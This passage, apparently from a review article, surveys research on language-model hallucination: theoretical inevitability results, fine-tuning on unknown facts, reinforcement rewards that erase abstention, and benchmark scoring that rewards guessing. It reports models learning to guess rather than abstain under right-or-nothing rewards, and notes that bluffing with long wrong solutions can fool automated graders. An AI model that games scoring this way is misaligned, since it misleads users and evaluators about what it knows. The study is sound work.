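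Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. In the example with ten people, a badly calibrated model might give the two missing people 60% of its probability instead of 20%, and then be wrong about 60% of the time. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, identify a simpler condition, innovation, which they define as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. They show that under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone doesn't prevent this.

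That follows fairly directly from the assumptions. If nothing distinguishes true unseen statements from false ones, and few are true, almost any new statement the model generates will be false. These assumptions describe birthdays reasonably well but arithmetic poorly, because a model that has learned to add can correctly work out sums it has never seen.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim that no language model can avoid hallucination, whatever its design or training data. They imagine a world with exactly one correct answer to each question, and count any other output as a hallucination. Their proof lists all the models of a given kind and all possible questions. It then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model on the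 list is therefore wrong at least once. In a stronger version, the correct answer to each question also differs from the answers of all earlier models on the list, so model 5 is wrong on question 5 and every question after it.

The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't explain much about fabrication in practice. It shows that for any model there is some set of correct answers that the model fails to match, but real facts, such as people's birthdays, aren't chosen to contradict a model. Xu and colleagues also give concrete tasks that are too hard for any fast program, such as listing every string of a given length. A wrong answer to one of these would be a computational failure, which has little in common with inventing a dissertation title.

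A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still rarely give users a wrong answer. Suppose users ask the first question half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and so on. A model that fails on every question from the 21st onwards will give a wrong answer only about once in a million questions. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* to show that with enough good data and a suitable training method, the probability of hallucination can be made as small as one likes. This is consistent with the result by Xu and colleagues. But it assumes nothing about patterns in the answers, so "enough" data presumably means data that covers nearly everything people will ask, and real training sets lack that coverage for one-off facts.

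The simplest objection to all these results is that a model can abstain. OpenAI's preprint describes a program that never hallucinates because it uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and responds to anything else with "I don't know". Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers can't hallucinate, and that their main theorem doesn't cover models that can consult outside sources. Hallucination is therefore not strictly inevitable, but that doesn't show that a system as broadly useful as a chatbot can avoid fabrication. Other theoretical work that the preprint cites finds that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text.

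### Testing the singleton prediction

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports the main experimental test. Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. They trained these on 10,000 true film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. A bigram model can produce a false statement by joining the first half of one fact to the second half of another, for example by giving a real film the wrong director. Miao and Kearns changed how often facts repeated to raise the singleton rate from 0% to 100%, and the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The theory allows this share to stay below the singleton rate because miscalibration also rose.

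They then trained four small transformers, versions of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower rates again led to fewer false statements. This is good evidence for the direction of the effect, but the exact relationship varied too much between models for Miao and Kearns to express it as a single number. Nobody appears to have measured the singleton rate of the text used to train a commercial model. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that published it, so an independent replication would be valuable.

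Miao and Kearns also tested a possible remedy, repeating a random 5% of the biographies ten times each late in training. In the smallest T5 model, this reduced the hallucination rate, measured as the share of freely generated biographies containing something false, by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, though it would have improved slightly without the repetition. The repetition deliberately miscalibrated the model, making it more likely to write about people it had learned well, which is less useful when a user chooses the subject. In the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, but repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8–10%.

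### Critics of the account

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that *Why language models hallucinate* misidentifies the cause of hallucination. It claims that hallucination is a structural consequence of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and that better incentives can change only how hallucination appears on the surface. It favours adding a separate component to the model as a remedy.

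This objection is partly right about letter counting and perhaps about references, where it matters how a model stores information. It is unconvincing about birthdays, because Theorem 1 holds for any system that assigns probabilities to text, not just transformers. The objection is also aimed mainly at Kalai and colleagues' separate argument that tests reward guessing. The two sides are closer on pretraining than they seem, since both hold that better incentives alone would not stop a base model from fabricating. OpenAI's own example of a system that never hallucinates relies on added components, a database and a calculator.

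When a finished chatbot invents a fact, the model may have been unable to retrieve the right one, or training may have rewarded it for answering anyway. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them experimentally. It proposes comparing questions that have a real but obscure answer with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer to either kind, but the honest reply differs, so a difference in behaviour would be hard to attribute to missing knowledge alone.

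## What fine-tuning does at the edge of a model's knowledge

After pretraining, a model still lacks many one-off facts, such as most people's birthdays. Whether the fine-tuned model makes up a date or abstains depends partly on whether anything inside it distinguishes the facts it has learned from those it hasn't, and on how fine-tuning affects the model's use of that distinction.

### How well a model can predict its own errors

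Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied this in Anthropic's base models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. When a multiple-choice question listed its options by letter, the largest model's probabilities for the letters were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects. Calibration on this format only requires comparing the given options. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both became much worse.

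In a harder test, the model answers a question, then sees the question and its answer again and has to label the answer true or false. Kadavath and colleagues call the probability it gives to "true" P(True). With a few examples in the prompt, answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. Showing the model several of its own answers to the same question also helped on short questions, presumably because a fact it has learned keeps coming up while guesses vary.

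They also trained the model to predict, before answering, whether it would be right, and called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, they added the question to the training data 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know", so the ideal prediction was 67%.

The table shows how well P(IK) separated questions the model could usually answer from those it couldn't. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that P(IK) is higher for a random question from the first group than for one from the second. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1.

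| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia therefore helped only partly on other tasks, and the model's calibration on new tasks was often poor. The model might also have learned which questions are hard for any model. To check, the researchers compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each predicted its own results somewhat better than the other's, so at least part of what each had learned was specific to that model.

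In a brief experiment, Kadavath and colleagues found that models fine-tuned with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. This adjustment raises each option's probability to the power 1/2.5 and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two options, 99% becomes 86%. The adjustment never changes which option is more probable, so RLHF had mostly exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information behind it. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that this adjustment can't repair.

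### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Some of this information is visible inside the model. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers. Researchers can train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the list into a few active components called features. Many features respond to something recognisable.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method on Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. In the base model, one feature responded mostly to known names of all four kinds, such as LeBron James and the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine". Another responded mostly to unknown names, such as "Turquoise Submarine" and an invented player called Wilson Brown.

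The researchers then strengthened these features in the version of Gemma fine-tuned for chat. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model with 2 billion parameters decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous player. Removing that feature made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-name feature had a smaller effect on average, but it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown. All these effects were weaker in the two larger models they tested.

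Because the features came from the base model, fine-tuning apparently taught Gemma to decline by using a distinction the model had already learned in pretraining. The features also affect how the model looks up facts. Components called attention heads carry information about a name to the place where the answer begins, and strengthening the unknown-name feature reduces the weight these heads give the name.

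Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead Claude to decline are active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features that suppress this default. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin doesn't, so Claude declines to say which sport he plays. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, Claude replied fairly consistently that he plays chess.

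This can also go wrong without any interference. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, which suppressed the refusal even though Claude had no reliable title to give, so it produced a plausible one. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined instead. A model may therefore abstain on an obscure person but invent facts about a moderately famous one, because it can recognise a name without having learned the particular fact it is asked for.

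This account is incomplete. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. The artificial changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan.

Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature in an earlier Gemma chat model that helped predict errors when the model did answer. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, and in ordinary text it activated on phrases such as "remains under investigation". Detectors can use internal signals like this even when the answer expresses no doubt. The models' own statements were less useful, since Gemma 2 still tended towards "yes" when asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown name.

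### Teaching facts the model lacks

John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, argued in a 2023 talk that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to hallucinate. Suppose a contractor writes an example answer that gives an obscure politician's birthday. If the model learned the date during pretraining, the example teaches it to state what it has learned. If it didn't, the example still trains it to give a specific date, and the model may learn to do the same for other people whose birthdays it hasn't learned. The contractor can't tell which case applies. If the contractor writes "I don't know" instead, the example could teach the model to withhold facts it has learned.

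Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the effect of such examples on one of Google's PaLM 2 base models. They first asked it short factual questions, such as who founded a company, repeating each question with ten different sets of examples in the prompt. For each set, they took the model's top answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. They called a fact "highly known" if every top answer was right, "maybe known" if only some were, "weakly known" if only sampled answers were right, and "unknown" if no answer was right.

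They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size. The table shows accuracy on new questions when the training data contained only one category. "Best" means the point where accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and "late" means after 50 passes.

| Facts in the training data | All questions, best | All questions, late | Highly known facts, best | Highly known facts, late |
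|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After long training on unknown facts, the model failed on almost half of the questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning. It learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so stopping early avoided most of the damage. Training only on the best-known facts wasn't ideal either, because including "maybe known" examples helped the model recall other facts it had learned less firmly.

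Across all their mixtures of known and unknown facts, a simple formula described the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here *k* is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has fitted, and *u* is the same share for unknown examples. If half the examples are unknown, fitting all the unknown ones should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. With that mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% at its best point to 38.8% after long training. It fell by less on types of question absent from the training data.

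This supports Schulman's warning about unfamiliar facts, but it doesn't directly test his explanation. The model answered every question when trained with ordinary labels, so the experiment couldn't show it guessing where it would otherwise have abstained. The experiment measured how many facts the model could no longer state correctly.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, came closer to testing the explanation. They proposed that when a model can't learn the right answers to unfamiliar training questions, it learns what kind of answer those questions usually have, and later gives the same kind of answer to other unfamiliar questions. In one test, they trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions in which the labels for unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. As new questions became less familiar,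 the model's answers approached the same split, though it still tended to answer familiar ones correctly.

They then trained three versions of the model on trivia. The first was trained on the true answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to each unfamiliar question, and it abstained more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third was trained on the same number of "I don't know" labels, but attached to random questions, and it abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. The number of "I don't know" labels therefore mattered less than whether they matched the gaps in the model's knowledge, as one would expect from Schulman's argument.

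*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for the loss of known facts. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other facts it had known beforehand peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. Without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

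Kaplan and colleagues reasoned that if the model were just learning to answer regardless of what it knew, any unfamiliar fact should do similar damage. To test this, they invented facts about places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and places with codes for names, such as "Loc_fcfb42". Learning that Bergadena is in Greece led the model to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. The coded places caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts, which also counts against the idea that the model was running out of space. They conclude that new facts mainly interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way. This fits an earlier finding, described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), that after a model learned new facts, the names used as answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts.

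Both explanations can be right, because Kaplan and colleagues count a hallucination only when a model gets wrong a question it used to answer correctly, while Schulman's argument also covers facts the model never knew. Even for known facts, the test Kaplan and colleagues used doesn't fully rule out a learned habit, because the model might have learned to answer freely only when it saw a code.

Interference is also easier to prevent than a shortage of facts. A penalty for moving away from the probabilities of a lightly fine-tuned copy, much like the KL penalty in RLHF, reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. With 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, the loss from the peak was 7.4 points without the penalty and 1.7 with it.

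### Rewarding only right answers

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, so nobody has to write down facts that it may lack. What it learns at the edge of its knowledge depends on the reward. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options lost 1.75 points on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but increasingly abstained when there was no penalty for doing so.

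The usual verifiable reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing correctly, guessing earns 0.05 on average and abstaining earns 0. Abstaining never earns more than the expected reward, so training on this reward never makes it more likely, and makes it less likely whenever the model has some chance of being right.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how reinforcement fine-tuning affects the way models respond to unanswerable questions. They created these questions by using OpenAI's o3-mini to alter competition maths problems, for example by deleting a condition, and checked the 246 problems in their test set by hand. They then trained four open models with PPO on the original, solvable problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know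 the answer.

After training, no model abstained on more than 2% of the altered problems. The highest abstention rate was 8% on an older set of unanswerable maths questions and 16% on unanswerable factual questions, such as "where are all aliens located?" Training reduced some abstention rates by more than 80%. One altered problem, about a set of consecutive numbers, omitted where the set began. The trained model assumed without any basis that there were 18 numbers, and answered 37.

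The choice of training problems is probably as much to blame as reinforcement learning itself. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) point out in *Abstain-R1* that most training of this kind assumes every question has an answer. When Shi and colleagues replaced a tenth of their training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for abstaining on them, the three larger models abstained on 70–99% of the unanswerable questions.

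On questions that have answers, losing the ability to abstain can be less harmful. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models with GRPO on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, using the same right-or-wrong reward. The table gives the share of all questions that each model got right, abstained on and got wrong.

| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
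| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, after | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |

Both models stopped abstaining after training and got more answers right. Llama had rarely abstained, so its error rate fell. Qwen had abstained on about a third of the questions. When it answered those questions instead, its rate of right answers rose by 14 percentage points and its error rate rose by 18.5. Whether reinforcement learning increases hallucination therefore depends on how much a model abstained beforehand and how often its new answers are right.

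A learned reward model has gaps in its knowledge too. Kang and colleagues found that a reward model trained on answers from GPT-3.5 greatly overrated text about unfamiliar subjects. They trained a second one on answers from Llama 2 7B, the base model for both the reward model and the policy. Llama's answers about unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong and had low scores, so the reward model learned to give low scores to text about such subjects. With this reward model, 64% of the facts in the policy's biographies were true, up from 53% with the first. For summaries of film and book plots, the share rose from 54% to 80%. The policy stated about as many true facts as before but far fewer false ones.

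Commercial reasoning models, which are trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, have shown a similar problem. OpenAI reported in a 2025 system card that o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more often than the older o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. It also noted that o3 made more claims overall, both true and false. This comparison can't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because o1 was also a reasoning model and the three may differ in size and pretraining.

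On SimpleQA, the later reasoning model gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini and gave far fewer wrong answers. Training a model to reason evidently doesn't have to stop it from abstaining, although OpenAI hasn't published enough about its methods to show what made the difference.

### Missing knowledge, failed recall and the habit of answering

A fabricated answer can have several causes at once. The model may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it but failed to recall it. In either case, it could have abstained, so its tendency to answer is also a cause. Because these causes overlap, the shares of fabricated answers attributed to each don't have to add up to 100%.

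Gekhman and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the first two. In their full dataset, 36% of the facts were unknown to the model, 17% weakly known, 23% maybe known and 24% highly known. After fine-tuning on that mixture, the model correctly answered 1.8% of questions about unknown facts, 14.1% about weakly known facts, 67.6% about maybe known facts and 98.0% about highly known facts. If the test questions were divided in the same way, about 61% of its errors concerned facts it had never produced before fine-tuning, and the other 39% concerned facts it had produced at least once.

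The boundary between known and unknown facts is blurred in both directions. A model that gets 170 attempts at a question can sometimes guess correctly. In one "weakly known" example, it called Scott McGrew a film director, an actor and a musician before giving the right answer, journalist. The model might also have stored an "unknown" fact in a form that these prompts failed to bring out.

The experiment by Gao, Huang and colleagues also suggests that models often fail to recall facts they have learned. Supervised fine-tuning on Natural Questions raised Llama's accuracy only from 38.7% to 40.0%, while reinforcement learning on the same questions raised it to 56.3%. Its accuracy on a separate set of biomedical questions rose from 55.8% to 66.0%. A right-or-wrong reward can reinforce only answers the model already produces, so much of this improvement probably came from better use of facts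 it had already learned. Learning the expected style of answer may also have helped.

Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answer to every unknown question in their half-and-half dataset with "I don't know", which changed how the model learned to handle gaps in its knowledge without teaching it new facts. At the best point in training, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, its errors fell from 57.0% to about 22%, and its right answers fell from 43.0% to about 36%. By this estimate, the habit of answering accounted for about three-fifths of the errors, and the model lost about one in six of its right answers when the habit was broken.

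## Measuring hallucination, and why common scoring rewards guessing

Gekhman and colleagues' model made far fewer errors after it learned to say "I don't know", but its share of right answers fell from 43% to about 36%. Most of the best-known tests of language models count only right answers, and scoring this way would rank the model below the version that guessed.

### Why guessing always pays

A test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else creates the same incentive as the usual verifiable reward. Under both, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the probability *p* of being right is above zero. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 1,000 such questions, guessing earns about 2.7 points more than abstaining and produces about 997 false statements.

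Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this. Even when it is unclear which answer a grader will accept, if the grader accepts at least one from a finite list, the answers' probabilities of being accepted add up to at least 100%. At least one answer therefore has some chance of scoring, while an abstention has none. The proof assumes that some answer other than an abstention is right, so it doesn't cover questions where "I don't know" is correct. BBQ, a test of social bias, has many such questions, including one that describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb.

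In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues checked ten tests used in four influential leaderboards, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets a 3 or 4, and a fair reply with faults such as hallucinations gets a 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below an answer with invented facts.

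Developers use such scores to choose training data, training methods and the version they release. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more hallucination tests won't help much while the main tests reward guessing. Their argument about incentives is plausible, but they don't measure how much any company's decisions depended on a leaderboard. Shi and colleagues provide more direct evidence from training. They used the same right-or-nothing rule as the reward for reinforcement learning, and the models almost stopped abstaining on unanswerable problems.

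### Putting a price on errors

The classic remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs *L* points and an abstention scores 0, answering earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average. This is above zero when *p*(1 + *L*) is greater than *L*, so the model should answer only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The threshold is zero when there is no penalty for errors, 50% when the penalty is 1 point, 75% when it is 3 points and 90% when it is 9.

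A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention 0.75, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and multiplying by 4 gives 1, −3 and 0, which are the scores under a penalty of 3 for wrong answers.

A penalty helps only if the model can estimate its chances of being right. A model that puts them at 80% when they are 40% will answer under a 3-point penalty and lose 1.4 points on average. The right size for the penalty also depends on the question. Kalai and colleagues point out that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the capacity limit of a lift. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't quantify the differences.

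Measuring calibration instead would not solve the problem. Humanity's Last Exam, which introduces a set of 2,500 very hard questions, reports how much models' stated confidence differs from their accuracy. A model that gets every question wrong and states 0% confidence each time would have a perfect calibration score.

### A test of the incentive

Kalai and colleagues tested whether common scoring would discourage a developer from adopting a method that reduces hallucination. They used the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, such as in which years the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. A language model, GPT-4.1, graded each response as right, wrong or not attempted.

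The method is a consistency check. The model answers the question twice, independently, and the same model then checks whether the two answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer, and if they don't, the model abstains.

The table gives results per 100 questions, without and with the check. The net score is right answers minus wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. The paper reports right answers and net scores, and subtracting the net score from the right answers gives the number of wrong answers to within about a point.

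| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 7 → 14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised its net score. For GPT-5, accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42, while the net score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A company that judged the check by accuracy would reject it, even though it removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's errors.

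The penalty for wrong answers doesn't need to be large to reverse this result. With the check, GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers and about 30 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, so the check improves its score once the penalty exceeds 7/30 of a point, or about a quarter. Gemini 3 Pro needs the largest penalty of the four models, about half a point.

The check takes three calls to the model instead of one, and it can't catch an error that the model makes both times, which is presumably why GPT-5 still got 14% of the questions wrong.

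### Telling the model how it will be scored

Tests that penalise errors have usually done so without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose an *open rubric*, a sentence in the question that states how answers are scored. It might state that a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, so the model should abstain if its answer is less than 50% likely to be right. If wrong answers lose no points, the rubric instructs the model to give its best guess.

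They repeated the experiment with this sentence added. Without any consistency check, stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's net score from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. Adding the check raised the scores to 30 and 26. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was instructed to always guess, so it had evidently been abstaining on a fair number of questions it could have answered correctly.

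With an open rubric, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero. At zero, however, the model has to guess, so a check that abstains makes no sense. The researchers instead used a prompt that had the model choose the better of its two answers, which raised accuracy by one or two points. The comparison therefore shows that a second answer can help under either rule, but not that abstaining has no downside.

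Scores under the larger penalties showed that the models were overconfident. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four models had negative scores without the check and would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's attempted answers were right, although it had been told to answer only when it was more than 75% confident.

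Open rubrics can also change which model ranks higher. With the plain questions, OpenAI's o4-mini ranked higher on accuracy, with 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. When instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower on the plain questions only because it abstained.

These are a developer's figures for its own products, and they depend on the settings. OpenAI's earlier figures for what seems to be the same newer model were 22% right and 26% wrong. Developers also choose which measure to emphasize. SimpleQA's creators didn't intend accuracy to be its main result, but Google used it that way when it announced Gemini 3. Anthropic reported a net score in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

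The main objection to open rubrics is that real users hardly ever state a penalty. Someone who asks about a drug dose doesn't add that a wrong answer would do nine times as much harm as a right one would do good. A model could learn to avoid guessing only when a question mentions penalties. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that questions without stated penalties are closer to real use. They add that a hidden penalty suited to each question could test whether a model accounts for how serious an error would be, though someone would first have to assess the harm.

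The objection limits what an open rubric can measure, but it doesn't justify using accuracy as the headline figure. A high score across several stated penalties shows that a model can adjust how often it abstains. A separate test, with ordinary questions, is needed to show whether the model abstains sensibly when nobody has told it the stakes. A company that deploys a model could also state the stakes in the standing instructions that come before a user's question.

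### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes the most detailed current figures. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, business, software, science and the humanities. A typical question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The model can't search the web and is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. This instruction is a kind of open rubric, but it doesn't include a numerical scoring rule.

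A second language model puts each response into one of four groups: correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and not attempted (*a*). The two main measures are

$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

The net score uses a penalty of 1. The hallucination rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer on the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

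In the 2025 results, GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right. Its hallucination rate was 81%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it didn't get right. That is about 49% of all the questions, so its net score was about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much smaller model, got only 16% right, but its hallucination rate was 26%. It gave wrong answers to about 22% of all the questions, so its net score was higher than GPT-5's, at about −6.

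According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it without having become worse. Scores from the old and new versions are not comparable.

On the new version, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting has the best accuracy, 79%, and the best net score, 67. The difference between these figures means that it got about 12% of all the questions wrong. It failed to give a fully correct answer to 21%, so its hallucination rate is about 57% (12 divided by 21). Because both published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

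About one in eight of Fable 5.2's answers on this test was wrong. The 57% covers only the questions it did not answer correctly, where it gave a wrong answer more often than it abstained or answered in part. It does not mean that more than half of what the model states is false.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate of any model, 4%, so it got at most about 4% of all the questions wrong. But the three highest net scores, from 64 to 67, all belong to versions of Fable 5.2. A model with a 4% hallucination rate could reach 64 by getting about two-thirds of the questions right, so Carbon must have got fewer right than that.

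LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%. Its name indicates 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Jackson and colleagues found that smaller models generally get fewer of these questions right, so its low rate almost certainly comes from declining most of them. That makes it safer than a small model that guesses, but not very useful as a source of facts.

Neither measure is enough to decide which model is best. A hypothetical cautious model that gets 60% right and has a hallucination rate of 4% gets 1.6% of all the questions wrong. At a penalty of 1 point per error, Fable 5.2 scores 67 and the cautious model about 58. The order reverses once the penalty exceeds about 1.8 points, so someone looking up a legal deadline might well prefer the cautious model, while someone collecting ideas to check later would prefer Fable 5.2.

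A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of 0. That score would have ranked it fourth out of 36 models in 2025. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could cut the penalty for a wrong answer to half a point, which would lower the confidence at which answering is worthwhile from 50% to a third. A model that answered everything and got half of it right would then score 25, ahead of one that declined everything.

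Artificial Analysis has published a tenth of the original questions. Across 86 models, scores on public and private questions were almost identical in October 2026, so there is no sign that developers gained much by training on the public ones. The scores are still a poor guide to everyday use, because Jackson and colleagues chose questions that only an expert could answer and tested them on leading models to make sure they were hard. The questions are also all in English, and many of the sources come from the United States and Britain.

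### Scoring long answers claim by claim

A biography or a legal memo can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so it can't be graded as simply right or wrong. Evaluators usually split the text into short statements with one fact each, check every statement against an encyclopedia or search results, and report the share that the source supports. FActScore, a method from 2023, made this approach popular. Kang and colleagues used a measure of this kind when they reported that 64% of the facts in their model's biographies were true.

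Counting claims gives much lower error figures than counting answers. If each biography makes 20 claims and each claim independently has a 5% chance of being false, then 5% of the claims are false, but 64% of the biographies contain at least one false claim. InstructGPT's raters marked whole answers for invented content, so their 21% can't be compared with a percentage of claims.

A score based only on the share of supported claims favours short, safe answers. For example, "Marie Curie was a scientist" scores 100%. Some methods therefore also give credit for the number of supported claims, up to a target. With a target of 20, that sentence would get a twentieth of the available credit. Much like *L*, the target sets how much useful information is worth a given number of errors.

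Splitting the text causes mistakes because a statement such as "She won it again eight years later" can't be understood without the sentence before it. The method also counts a true but obscure fact as false if the encyclopedia it checks against doesn't mention it.

Another option is to give no credit for work that contains a serious fabrication. The current version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, which Artificial Analysis runs, compares each piece of legal work with the documents that came with the task and gives no credit if it finds a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement. A model now does better to leave out any uncertain detail that the task doesn't require.

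### How automated graders err

Nearly all these tests use a language model as the grader. Kalai and colleagues note that such graders sometimes mark long, incorrect solutions as correct, even in mathematics. This also encourages bluffing, since a model can gain points by making an error hard to follow.

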